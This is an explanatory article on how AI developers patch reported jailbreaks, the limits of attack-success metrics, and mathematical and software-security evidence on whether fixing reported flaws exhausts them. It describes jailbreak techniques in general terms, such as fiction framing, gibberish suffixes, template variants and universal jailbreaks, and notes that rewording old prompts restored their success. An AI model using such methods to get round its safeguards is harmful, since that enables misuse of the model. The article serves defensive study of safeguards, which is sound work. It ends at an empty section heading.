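# Patching reported jailbreaks and what fewer public reports can show

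## How jailbreaks are reported and patched

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. Many developers also filter what users type and what the model answers. Jailbreaks typically get past these safeguards by disguising the request or surrounding it with text that changes how the model treats it. Users began trading jailbreaks as soon as ChatGPT came out in late 2022. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,405 of them over the following year from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets.

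Developers usually patch the jailbreaks they hear about. A patch is any change a developer makes to stop a reported jailbreak, whether to a filter, the model's training, or the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). If fewer new jailbreaks become public after a few years of patching, the models may have become harder to misuse. But the patches may have stopped only the prompts that were already known, or people may have stopped posting what they find.

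### Terms

A bookshop might tell its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. If a customer asks for the ending of a detective story and is refused, then gets it by asking for a scene in a school play, the second request is a jailbreak. If the customer replaces the story's title with a blank and posts the request online, it becomes a template, a fixed prompt into which anyone can insert a forbidden request. Someone else might change the school play to a radio drama. This is a variant, a changed version of a known attack that exploits the same weakness. In this case, the weakness is that the chatbot stops following its rule when a request looks like fiction. All the attacks that exploit this weakness form an attack family, and one good repair could block them all.

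How broadly to define a family of jailbreaks is partly a matter of judgement. A jailbreak framed as a radio drama counts as new if the known weakness is "school plays", but not if it is "fiction". Any claim that new kinds of attack are becoming rarer therefore depends on how broadly the families are defined.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth and potential harm, but a raw count of public reports weights them all equally. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one forbidden request or a few, while a universal jailbreak is one method that unlocks a wide range of them. Davies (2025) likens a universal jailbreak to a "recipe" for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic remark. His talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, covers his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by attacking them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used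 a stricter test in one trial of its filters, requiring a single jailbreak to get answers to all ten forbidden queries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its newest models, classes jailbreaks as minor if they reach only requests that the company blocks as a precaution and considers very unlikely to do harm.

### From discovery to retesting

Hobbyists, academics, developers' own staff and outside testers all find jailbreaks, and they must choose whether to publish them or tell the developer privately. Shen and colleagues privately notified five organisations, including OpenAI, but only one had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted their paper. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that even experienced researchers struggle to learn where to send a report, which helps to explain why so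 many jailbreaks end up on social media. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns for certain types of harm (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). Jailbreaks reported privately may never appear in public reports.

The developer then tries to reproduce the result. This can be difficult because a model's answers vary between tries and because users reach the same model through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Reproducing the result should also establish whether the safeguards were meant to stop that output. Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it,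 and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. A tally of public jailbreak claims would include this one even though Anthropic disputed it.

Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that concern hacking. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so the same weakness can rank as more urgent if somebody has posted it. Reviewers can also raise the grade of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

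Rerunning the reported prompt is the weakest test of a jailbreak patch, though the most obvious. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of open-source programs that needed several patches for one vulnerability, recommends checking that the original exploit fails, that normal functions still work and that the fix has not introduced new flaws. For a jailbreak patch, checking normal functions mostly means looking for false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. *P2Patch* (2026) describes an automated repair system for ordinary software that also attacks its own patches. An attacking component looks for a different route to the same flaw, and the system adds every route that works to the list of attacks that the next version of the patch must stop. The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, so finishing without a new bypass shows only that none was found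 in those rounds.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes much the same for jailbreaks. In its example, the developer patches every 24 hours. When a hired attacker finds a jailbreak during testing, the developer creates several variations of it and gives them to other testers. Without these variations, the test would trigger patching too few times to judge accurately how well it works.

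A jailbreak patched in one model may still work on others. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. SecurityWeek described two persona-based jailbreaks that no longer worked on ChatGPT but did work on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### What each kind of patch can reach

The fastest patch is text matching. The developer writes a pattern that occurs in the reported prompt, and the system rejects any input that contains it. Quanta Magazine explained in December 2025 that repairs tend to follow reports quickly because no one has to retrain the model. Such a filter catches only the wording it matches, but this can be enough for a while against attacks with a conspicuous form. When researchers found that adding strings of apparent nonsense to the end of a question could make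 chatbots comply, developers soon learned to block gibberish. A team at the University of Maryland then built a tool that generates jailbreaks in readable language, which are harder to detect, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*.

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that blocks harmful requests or answers, and a developer can patch it by retraining it on the reported attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, developed a way to do this from very few examples. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak of each type and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden topics. They trained the classifier on these and ordinary harmless queries, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before. Because the classifier learns from many versions of an attack, it can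 block rewordings that nobody listed, and in their tests it blocked unseen variants better than text patterns did.

Some patches change what the classifier reads. Anthropic's first system checked requests and answers separately, and some attacks got through because each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement, a classifier that reads the two together. It cut successful attempts by human testers by more than half but used 50% more computation, an increase that later design changes reduced. This patch targeted a family of attacks, while most patches that follow a single report are narrower. Even a successful one can increase false positives, as Anthropic found when it retrained a classifier for Fable 5.

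Changing the system prompt takes little work, since the developer only adds a few sentences that warn the model about a tactic. Peng and colleagues tested a similar defense, in which a language model writes a passage that the system attaches to every user's message. An instruction can describe the purpose of an attack, so it can apply to wordings that its author never saw. But it relies on the model following instructions, and many jailbreaks work by overriding them.

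Further training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on unsafe prompts paired with the right responses, or rewards it for safe answers, until it is likely to refuse. The result depends on how well this training generalises to prompts outside the training set. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) points out that an attacker can search for prompts so different from the training examples that the training no longer works on them, and questions whether anyone could filter out all such prompts. This kind of patch is also hard for outsiders to assess, because a new version of a model usually includes many other changes.

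Account bans are patches only in a loose sense, since they act on the user and don't change the model. Companies told The Irish Times for *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) that they monitor activity with separate tools and ban accounts that behave suspiciously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study and counter jailbreaks. A ban can interrupt a real attempt at misuse, which is valuable, but it doesn't fix the weakness, so another user with the same template will get the same answer. If the banned users are also the ones who used to post the jailbreaks they found, there will be fewer public reports even though the model hasn't changed.

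### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a patch is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the forbidden output. This rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model.

The measured success rate of jailbreaks depends mostly on which attacks the testers try. If 100 attacks all work, and 90 are copies of published templates and 10 are new variants, a text filter that stops only the copies lowers the rate from 100% to 10%. For a person who writes new variants, the rate is still 100%. Testing with public prompts therefore overstates the protection when a developer has patched those prompts. It also leaves out adaptive attackers, who study the current defence and change their attacks to suit it. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but participants in a later bounty programme still found a universal jailbreak.

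The number of tries matters nearly as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that published rates often give the share of forbidden goals that an attacker reached at least once within the tries allowed. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. This is 98% when *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, the number of tries used in one well-known study. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2, without a jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single try. The gap is too large to ignore, but it is only a rough guide because the two studies used different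 judges.

A judge, human or automatic, has to decide which outputs count as successes, and judges make mistakes. If *a* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (true positive rate × *a*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *a*)),

where the false positives are harmless outputs that the judge takes for successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, one model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Two success rates from before and after a patch are comparable only if the goals, the number of tries and the judging stayed the same. Even then, a fixed set of attacks shows whether those attacks still work, and it takes new attackers to show how hard the model has become to attack.

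### Three explanations for fewer reports

A falling report stream has three candidate explanations:

- (a) Attacks have become harder to find.
- (b) Developers have blocked the known templates, and the weaknesses behind them remain.
- (c) People search less, or publish less of what they find.

Critics of current practice mostly have (b) in mind. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, call the usual repairs "bandaids" that target one attack mechanism and may leave many similar ones open. The popular name is "whack-a-mole", after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. jeybird248, in the opinion post *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, uses the term for layered defences that each new channel, such as images or audio, can get around. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, in a passage that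 the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes, apply it to the related problem of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in 2023. An update to ChatGPT had disabled most of the old jailbreak prompts, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

However, the metaphor leaves out the effort an attacker puts into each new attack. If each new variant takes longer to find than the one before, patching one report after another slowly turns (b) into (a). Whether that happens is an empirical question.

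All three explanations predict fewer reports, so the count alone is not enough to distinguish them. But they predict different results when a tester retests the models.

| Explanation | Old prompts | New variants | Effort a fresh expert needs | Success in domains the developer did not prioritise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Attacks are harder to find | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Clearly higher than before | Lower too, if the improvement is general; otherwise still high |
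| (b) Templates blocked, weaknesses remain | Mostly fail | Often work | Little higher than before | High, except with known templates |
| (c) Less searching or publishing | Work unless already patched | Work about as well as before | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Rerunning old prompts takes the least effort of these tests, but it cannot distinguish (a) from (b). Trying new variants can, and so can measuring how many hours a skilled attacker needs, provided the attacker is free to adapt. The last column is there because developers harden some subjects much more than others, so a single verdict on a model can be wrong for some subjects. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

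More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and one can cause another. A developer may make biological misuse hard to unlock and do little more than block jailbreak templates in other areas, while hobbyists lose interest in jailbreaking. Some of them may leave because the easy jailbreaks are gone, in which case (a) causes (c), and the public count will fall faster than the models improve. Private bounties, by contrast, can pay skilled people to search harder and keep the results private.

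## What falling reports mean in mathematical models of finding and fixing

Nobody knows how many jailbreaks still work on a deployed AI model, so nobody can compare a falling count of reports with the number that remain. A mathematical model starts from a stated number of flaws, so anyone can work out how many remain at each step and compare that with the number of new finds.

### Repairing a fixed list of attacks

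Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated finding and fixing is enough to protect an AI system. Their simplest case has a fixed list of *N* attacks and runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the current defence stops some attacks, and the rest form the unresolved set. During the round, the developer learns of some unresolved attacks and repairs the system.

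The main result needs three assumptions. First, every repair works, so an attack the developer learns of in one round has stopped working by the next. Second, repairs last, so no later update reopens an attack. Third, in every round there is a probability of at least ε that the developer will learn of any given unresolved attack, however long it has escaped notice.

Under these assumptions, a single attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, because finding it means fixing it. To survive *t* rounds it has to escape every time, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The probability that at least one of several attacks survives is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so for the whole list

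probability that any attack remains after *t* rounds ≤ *N*(1 − ε)^*t*.

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, this bound is still above 1 after 500 rounds, which makes it useless, but it falls to about 4% after 1,000 rounds. It keeps shrinking towards zero, so the developer eventually repairs everything on the list. If ε were 0.1%, reaching the same bound would take about ten times as long.

The third assumption also connects the number of reports to the number of unresolved attacks. If each unresolved attack has at least a chance ε of being found in a round, the expected number of finds is at least ε times the number of unresolved attacks, so the number unresolved is at most the expected finds divided by ε. With two expected finds a round and ε = 1%, no more than 200 attacks remain. A falling count would be good evidence of progress if somebody knew ε, but ε is hard to estimate from reports because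 it is the chance of finding the best-hidden attack on the list, and most reports are of attacks that are easy to find.

People also have to keep looking for attacks. Majumdar and Chavan show that an attack will still eventually be repaired even if the chance of finding it shrinks over time, as long as the chances for successive rounds add up without limit. If the chance shrinks faster than that, the attack may never be found. For example, if the chance is 25% in the first round and halves in every later one, the attack has about a 58% probability of never being found, but reports will still stop.

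### When one repair closes a family

A developer who had to repair every attack separately would need a long time. In an example from Majumdar and Chavan, each round draws one attack at random from the original list, including those already repaired. If the list has 100 attacks and *k* are unresolved, the probability of drawing an unresolved one is *k*/100, so the average wait for the next repair is 100/*k* rounds. The first repair takes one round, and the last takes 100 on average. The average waits add up to 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519 rounds.

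If the 100 attacks form 10 families of equal size and each repair closes a whole family, the same sum becomes 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds. This reduces the number of rounds by a factor of nearly 18, mostly because the developer no longer has to wait for the last few individual attacks to turn up.

In this example, when each repair closes one attack, the expected number of finds per round equals the share of attacks still open. So if finds have dropped by three quarters, about three quarters of the attacks are gone. This holds only because every attack is equally easy to find.

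Majumdar and Chavan also cover families that differ in how likely testers are to hit them. If testers have a chance η of hitting a given family in each round, the average wait for its repair is at most 1/η, and the average time to finish is at most the sum of these waits. Nine families with η = 10% and one with η = 0.1% give a limit of 1,090 rounds, 1,000 of which come from the one obscure family. If a patch closes the family only half the time and otherwise does no damage, the limit doubles.

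### A falling count with most flaws still open

The number of reports can be very misleading when some flaws are easier to find than others. Imagine a chatbot with 100 easy flaws and 10,000 obscure ones. Each month, somebody finds each easy flaw with probability 0.2 and each obscure flaw with probability 0.0005. The developer hears about every discovery immediately and fixes that flaw perfectly, but the fix closes no other flaws.

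| Time | Easy flaws left | Obscure flaws left | Expected finds in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10,000 | 25 |
| After 1 year | 7 | 9,940 | 6.3 |
| After 2 years | Under 1 | 9,881 | 5.0 |
| After 5 years | 0 | 9,704 | 4.9 |

Over the first year, the expected number of finds drops by three quarters, but about 98.5% of the flaws remain. That number is the sum of the chances of finding each remaining flaw. At the start, the 100 easy flaws contribute 20 to the sum and the 10,000 obscure ones contribute 5, so the total depends mostly on the easy flaws until they run out.

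The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar from ordinary software. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that many faults rarely cause failures and a few often do, and describes this as the usual experience in software engineering. Whether jailbreaks follow this pattern is unknown.

The year of fixing made the chatbot harder to break for someone who searches in the usual way. At the start, a person making a hundredth of everyone's combined effort would have needed a little under four months on average to find a first flaw. A year later, the same person would need about fifteen months. But someone with a new technique that finds each obscure flaw with a probability of 1% a month would find about 99 of them in the first month.

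Finds could drop nearly as much if people lost interest in searching. If the developer fixed nothing and people searched three quarters less, the expected finds would fall from 25 a month to between 6 and 7.

Safety also depends on how severe the remaining flaws are. If one of the obscure flaws is a universal jailbreak that gets the chatbot to help with biological weapons, it has a 99.4% chance of still being there after a year and a 94% chance after ten. If instead the easy flaws are the dangerous ones and the obscure ones unlock only mild insults, the chatbot has become much safer even though nearly all its flaws remain.

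When flaws are this plentiful, a well-resourced defender can also miss the one an attacker finds. *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example in which an attacker finds one bug in a year, while the defender, with far more testing, finds 100,000. The defender has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. The defender would find it after ten years, but by then the attacker would have nine more.

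### A worst-case bound from software reliability

Many flaws may matter little if they rarely cause trouble. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how often a program can still fail after a period of use and repair, given only the number of faults it started with.

Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate λ for as long as it stays in the program, and that the developer removes it at its first failure. The fault survives a usage time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

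λ × e^(−λ*t*).

Faults with a high λ have probably gone by then, and those with a very low λ contribute little even if they remain. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1/*t*, where the contribution is 1/(e*t*), with e ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, whatever its rate, so *N* faults together cause failures at a rate of at most

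*N*/(e*t*).

A program that started with 100 faults will, after 1,000 hours of use, fail on average no more than once every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours the bound is once every 272 hours. The bound can be very loose because it assumes that all the faults have the worst possible rate. For the imaginary chatbot it allows about 310 finds a month after a year, roughly 50 times the true figure.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of failure records. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were at least as long as the bound implied, and the one that fell far short came from a fault introduced by a correction. They argue that such mistakes make little difference in the long run, because users eventually expose the new fault too. If each fault has to cause *d* failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes *d* times higher.

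The calculation assumes that people keep using the program in the same way. A fault's rate λ depends on how often users do the thing that triggers it, and past use gives little evidence about parts of the program that nobody used. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* gives an example with two branches of equal length. During testing, 99% of runs go down one branch and 1% down the other. If real users then split evenly between the two, the bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. By the same formula, the bound would rise about 34-fold for a user who always took the rarely tested branch.

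An adaptive attacker deliberately changes the pattern of use. A developer can fix the flaws that millions of ordinary conversations trigger, but the attacker then looks for flaws that those conversations did not trigger. Bishop's bound would fall again if use settled into the new pattern and the developer kept fixing flaws, but an attacker who finds one area patched can move to another.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that the expected harm per use is at least the probability that the use comes from an adversary, times the probability that the adversary succeeds, times the loss from a success. If one use in 1,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time, one use in 2,000 ends in a successful attack, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake on ordinary traffic.

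### Fixed guardrails and updated ones

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes that for any fixed set of guardrails, some harmful prompt will get through. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about arithmetic.

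His proof concerns statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n*". For any *n*, this is true of infinitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short or shorter. Suppose a checker could verify it for one of them. A small program could then search all prompts and possible proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for a large *n* this program is much shorter than *n*. It would print a prompt that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. The checker must therefore fail to verify some true statements of this kind.

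However, a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocks everything, for example, would be useless but would let no attack through. The proof doesn't include the further argument needed to get from the unprovable statement to a successful jailbreak.

Amer and colleagues prove a related limit more directly, for filters that check a model's outputs. If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether a text breaks it. Otherwise every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The proof sets no minimum on how often the mistakes happen in practice. For outputs of limited length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because the forbidden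 texts could all be listed. Vassilev extends his own result to models with limited input length, arguing that in practice the limits are so large that no organisation could test every prompt that fits.

Neither result settles what a developer can achieve by updating the guardrails. Majumdar and Chavan give a simple example with an infinite numbered list of attacks, in which the developer blocks one more attack each round. After round 50, the defence stops the first 50 attacks, and infinitely many still work. The defence is incomplete in every round, consistent with Vassilev's conclusion, but every attack is eventually blocked, including attack 1,000 in round 1,000.

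Their theorem for growing attack surfaces generalises this. New attacks may become possible over time, for example because a model accepts longer conversations or gains access to tools. If repairs work and last, and each attack has some fixed minimum chance of discovery once it is possible, the developer will eventually stop each one. For any fixed limit on length, eventually no attack within that limit works. But while the limit keeps rising, some attack may always be open, and an attacker needs only one that is open when they use it. In the numbered example, the developer closes one attack every round for ever, but the number still open never falls.

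Vassilev himself thinks that updating helps, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, aiming to make them require more resources than attackers have. Majumdar and Chavan include those resources in a game where the developer decides how much to invest in defence before the attacker decides how hard to search. In both accounts, the effort an attacker needs matters more than whether the list of attacks is complete.

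### Where language models break the assumptions

Users can reword a jailbreak almost without limit. Vassilev points out that adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces another, longer forbidden prompt, so there is no longest forbidden prompt. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar result for computer programs, that no finite blacklist can cover an infinite set of dangerous ones.

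Real models limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible attacks is finite, but it is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Even if only a minute fraction of them are jailbreaks, no developer could receive a report of each one. If a developer can handle 1,000 reports a round and a million wordings still work, the average wording has at most a 0.1% chance of being found in that round, and the minimum chance of discovery, ε, can't be higher than that average.

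Bishop and Bloomfield considered the extreme case, a program with infinitely many faults that each cause almost no failures. Testing and fixing such a program does not change its failure rate. The same would be true of a chatbot whose developer blocked one wording at a time. A developer can draw real hope from the theorems only if *N* counts families and each repair closes a family, or at least has a fair chance of closing it.

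Majumdar and Chavan count an attack as stopped when its probability of success falls below a chosen threshold, because a model's answers vary between tries. They warn that one retest in which the attack fails doesn't establish this. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time will fail 95% of single retests. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester must see the attack fail 299 times in a row. The count of "stopped" attacks therefore depends on how many tries the developer allows for.

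The assumption that repairs last is also doubtful. Majumdar and Chavan cite earlier research in which further training of a model disrupted its safety training. They propose that developers keep a growing collection of past attacks and harmless prompts, and require every update to block all the attacks and none of the harmless prompts. A developer would need a separate argument to show that an update blocks a whole family of attacks.

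Lost repairs could keep many attacks open. Suppose testers have a 5% chance of finding each open attack in a round, and each repaired attack has a 1% chance of reopening. The share of open attacks then settles at 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, however long the developer keeps fixing what testers find. If 1,000 attacks are open at the start, the number found falls from 50 a round to about 8 and stays there. This assumes that testers keep trying old attacks along with new ones. If they look only for new ones, the number found falls to zero while old attacks start working again.

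## Whether fixing reported flaws has used them up in ordinary software

If repairs use up a program's flaws, people who keep searching the same version should find fewer each year. Ordinary software has public records long enough to check this. Two studies from the 2000s checked and disagreed, partly because a slow decline is hard to see in a few years of data.

### Little sign of depletion in most programs

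In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, NIST's public index of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit). He kept the programs with at least 20 entries and known release dates. ICAT did not record when a flaw had entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. This gave him 1,391 vulnerabilities with a usable starting date.

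He then fitted a standard reliability model, in which people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number left. If each find leads to a repair, the rate after time *t* is

*A* × e^(−*t*/θ),

where *A* is the starting rate and θ is larger the more slowly the rate falls. The total number of flaws is *A* × θ. If the rate doesn't fall at all, the supply of flaws is in effect infinite.

Rescorla first looked at single versions of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities. Neither a straight line nor the exponential curve showed a significant decline in discoveries for any of them, and the discoveries for Windows NT were too irregular to fit the exponential curve. He also grouped the flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only in the 1999 group.

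Pooling all the flaws did produce a falling curve, with *A* = 31.3 finds a month and θ = 48.6 months, or about 1,521 flaws in total. On this fit, half the flaws are found after 48.6 × ln 2 months, or about 2.8 years. (Rescorla's text gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) Rescorla thought even this decline was too fast, because his records covered only a few years. Programs released late in the period were not yet old enough to have late finds, which by itself makes finds seem to decline with age. When he kept only the most severe vulnerabilities, the decline was slightly slower, so there was no sign that the dangerous ones run out first.

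Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The FreeBSD data covered 39 flaws over about three years, few enough that a real decline could easily go unnoticed. His only measure of how hard people were searching was also the number of flaws they found, which was what he was trying to explain. The rate could have stayed steady because more people were searching, even as fewer flaws remained.

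### A slow decline in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, distrusted ICAT's dates because the index often left out old versions, which made flaws look younger than they were. They instead studied one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers put security first and keep a public record of every change to the code. For each vulnerability, they found the first attempted repair, then read back through older versions of the code to find where the flaw first appeared. If they were unsure, they chose the earliest possible date. Their record covered seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998.

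People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, and 87 of them (62%) were already present in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 2.3, so the old code was not obviously worse than the new.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had about three years of records for FreeBSD and Red Hat, so he could hardly have detected a decline this slow in either. But he had nearly seven years for Windows NT and Solaris, so the length of the record can't be the whole explanation.

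Half of the reported old flaws took more than two and a half years to find. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability models. Using the only one that passed their tests, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 still in the code.

The total number of reports fell much less than the number of old flaws. OpenBSD has a new release about every six months, and Ozment and Schechter's counts can be added up by release:

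| Period | Flaws already in version 2.3 | Flaws from later code | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 releases | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Last 8 releases | 32 | 35 | 67 |

Old flaws fell from about eight per release to four, but the total fell only from about ten to eight because new code kept adding flaws. Counting only the total would have hidden most of the decline in old flaws. A steady stream of jailbreak reports could similarly hide progress on old weaknesses.

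Ozment and Schechter warn that the rate of discovery depends on the effort and skill of the people searching, and vulnerability reports don't record either. If half the searchers had moved to another system, reports would have fallen by about as much as they did. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. The number of fixes may therefore depend on effort, although a burst of reports could also bring in more people to fix the flaws.

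OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it because if its careful developers hadn't achieved a decline, less careful ones presumably wouldn't either. The decline in OpenBSD doesn't show that other programs improve too.

Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline for OpenBSD, but the larger data set showed that the decline started later and was slower. Later work has mostly supported the slow decline. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. It concluded that both become less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

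### Attackers who return to patched flaws

A repair shrinks the pool of flaws only if it closes the flaw it targets. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, has looked for repairs that failed to do this. It studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available, and asked how many were variants of flaws already public.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were variants of previously reported flaws. For some of them, the attacker only had to change a line or two of an older attack. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022, including four variants of zero-days from the year before. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants out of 41 zero-days, or 41%, the most recent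 yearly share.

Stone calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of a bug, and comprehensive if it covers every place where the bug needs fixing. Many patches blocked only the route that the reported attack had taken. One group of attackers exploited four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer in two years. In each, the browser lost track of memory that was still in use. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw didn't even stop the original demonstration. Microsoft also patched a flaw in Windows' printing component by changing how programs pass memory addresses to that component. This changed how an attacker had to trigger the flaw but didn't remove it. A fuller patch seven months later checks that every copying operation stays within the message being processed.

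Later changes to software can also undo a repair. Developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally reopened it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Stone estimates that more thorough patching and regression tests, which check that old repairs still work, could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022.

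The rise from 25% to 41% is weak evidence that patches got worse. With so few cases it could be chance, and Google points out that defenders may have become better at recognising variants. Neither figure measures the proportion of patches that fail, because both are shares of the flaws that attackers exploited. They do show that well-resourced attackers often found it worthwhile to search near flaws that someone had already reported.

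The yearly totals are even harder to interpret. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) counted 58 zero-days, more than twice as many as the year before, and attributed the rise mainly to better detection and disclosure. At least 12 of them would probably have stayed unknown if Apple and Google's Android team had not begun to label exploited flaws in their security notices. A year later, Google's total for 2021 was 69. In *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, Stone and Sadowski (2024) reported a 2021 total of 106, after two Google teams had worked together on the review.

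The total can also fall because attackers need fewer new flaws when old ones still work, as they often did on Android phones in 2022. The chip designer ARM fixed one flaw in October of that year and Google found attackers using it in November, but Android's security update did not include the fix until the following April.

In the newest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that years of hardening have worked, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Business software and equipment accounted for a record 48% of zero-days, so some attackers may have changed targets.

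Repeated discoveries of the same flaw depend less on total effort. Suppose two people each find 10 flaws at random. If the program has 100 flaws, they should have about one find in common, but if it has 10,000, the expected overlap is only 0.01. Google saw more repeated discoveries in 2022, among attackers as well as researchers, and considered this good news for defenders. However, it could not measure the rate, and it noted that people who read the same published research tend to look in the same places. Overlap between independent jailbreak hunters would be worth recording for the same reason, though it too may partly reflect shared reading.

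### Software fixes and model fixes

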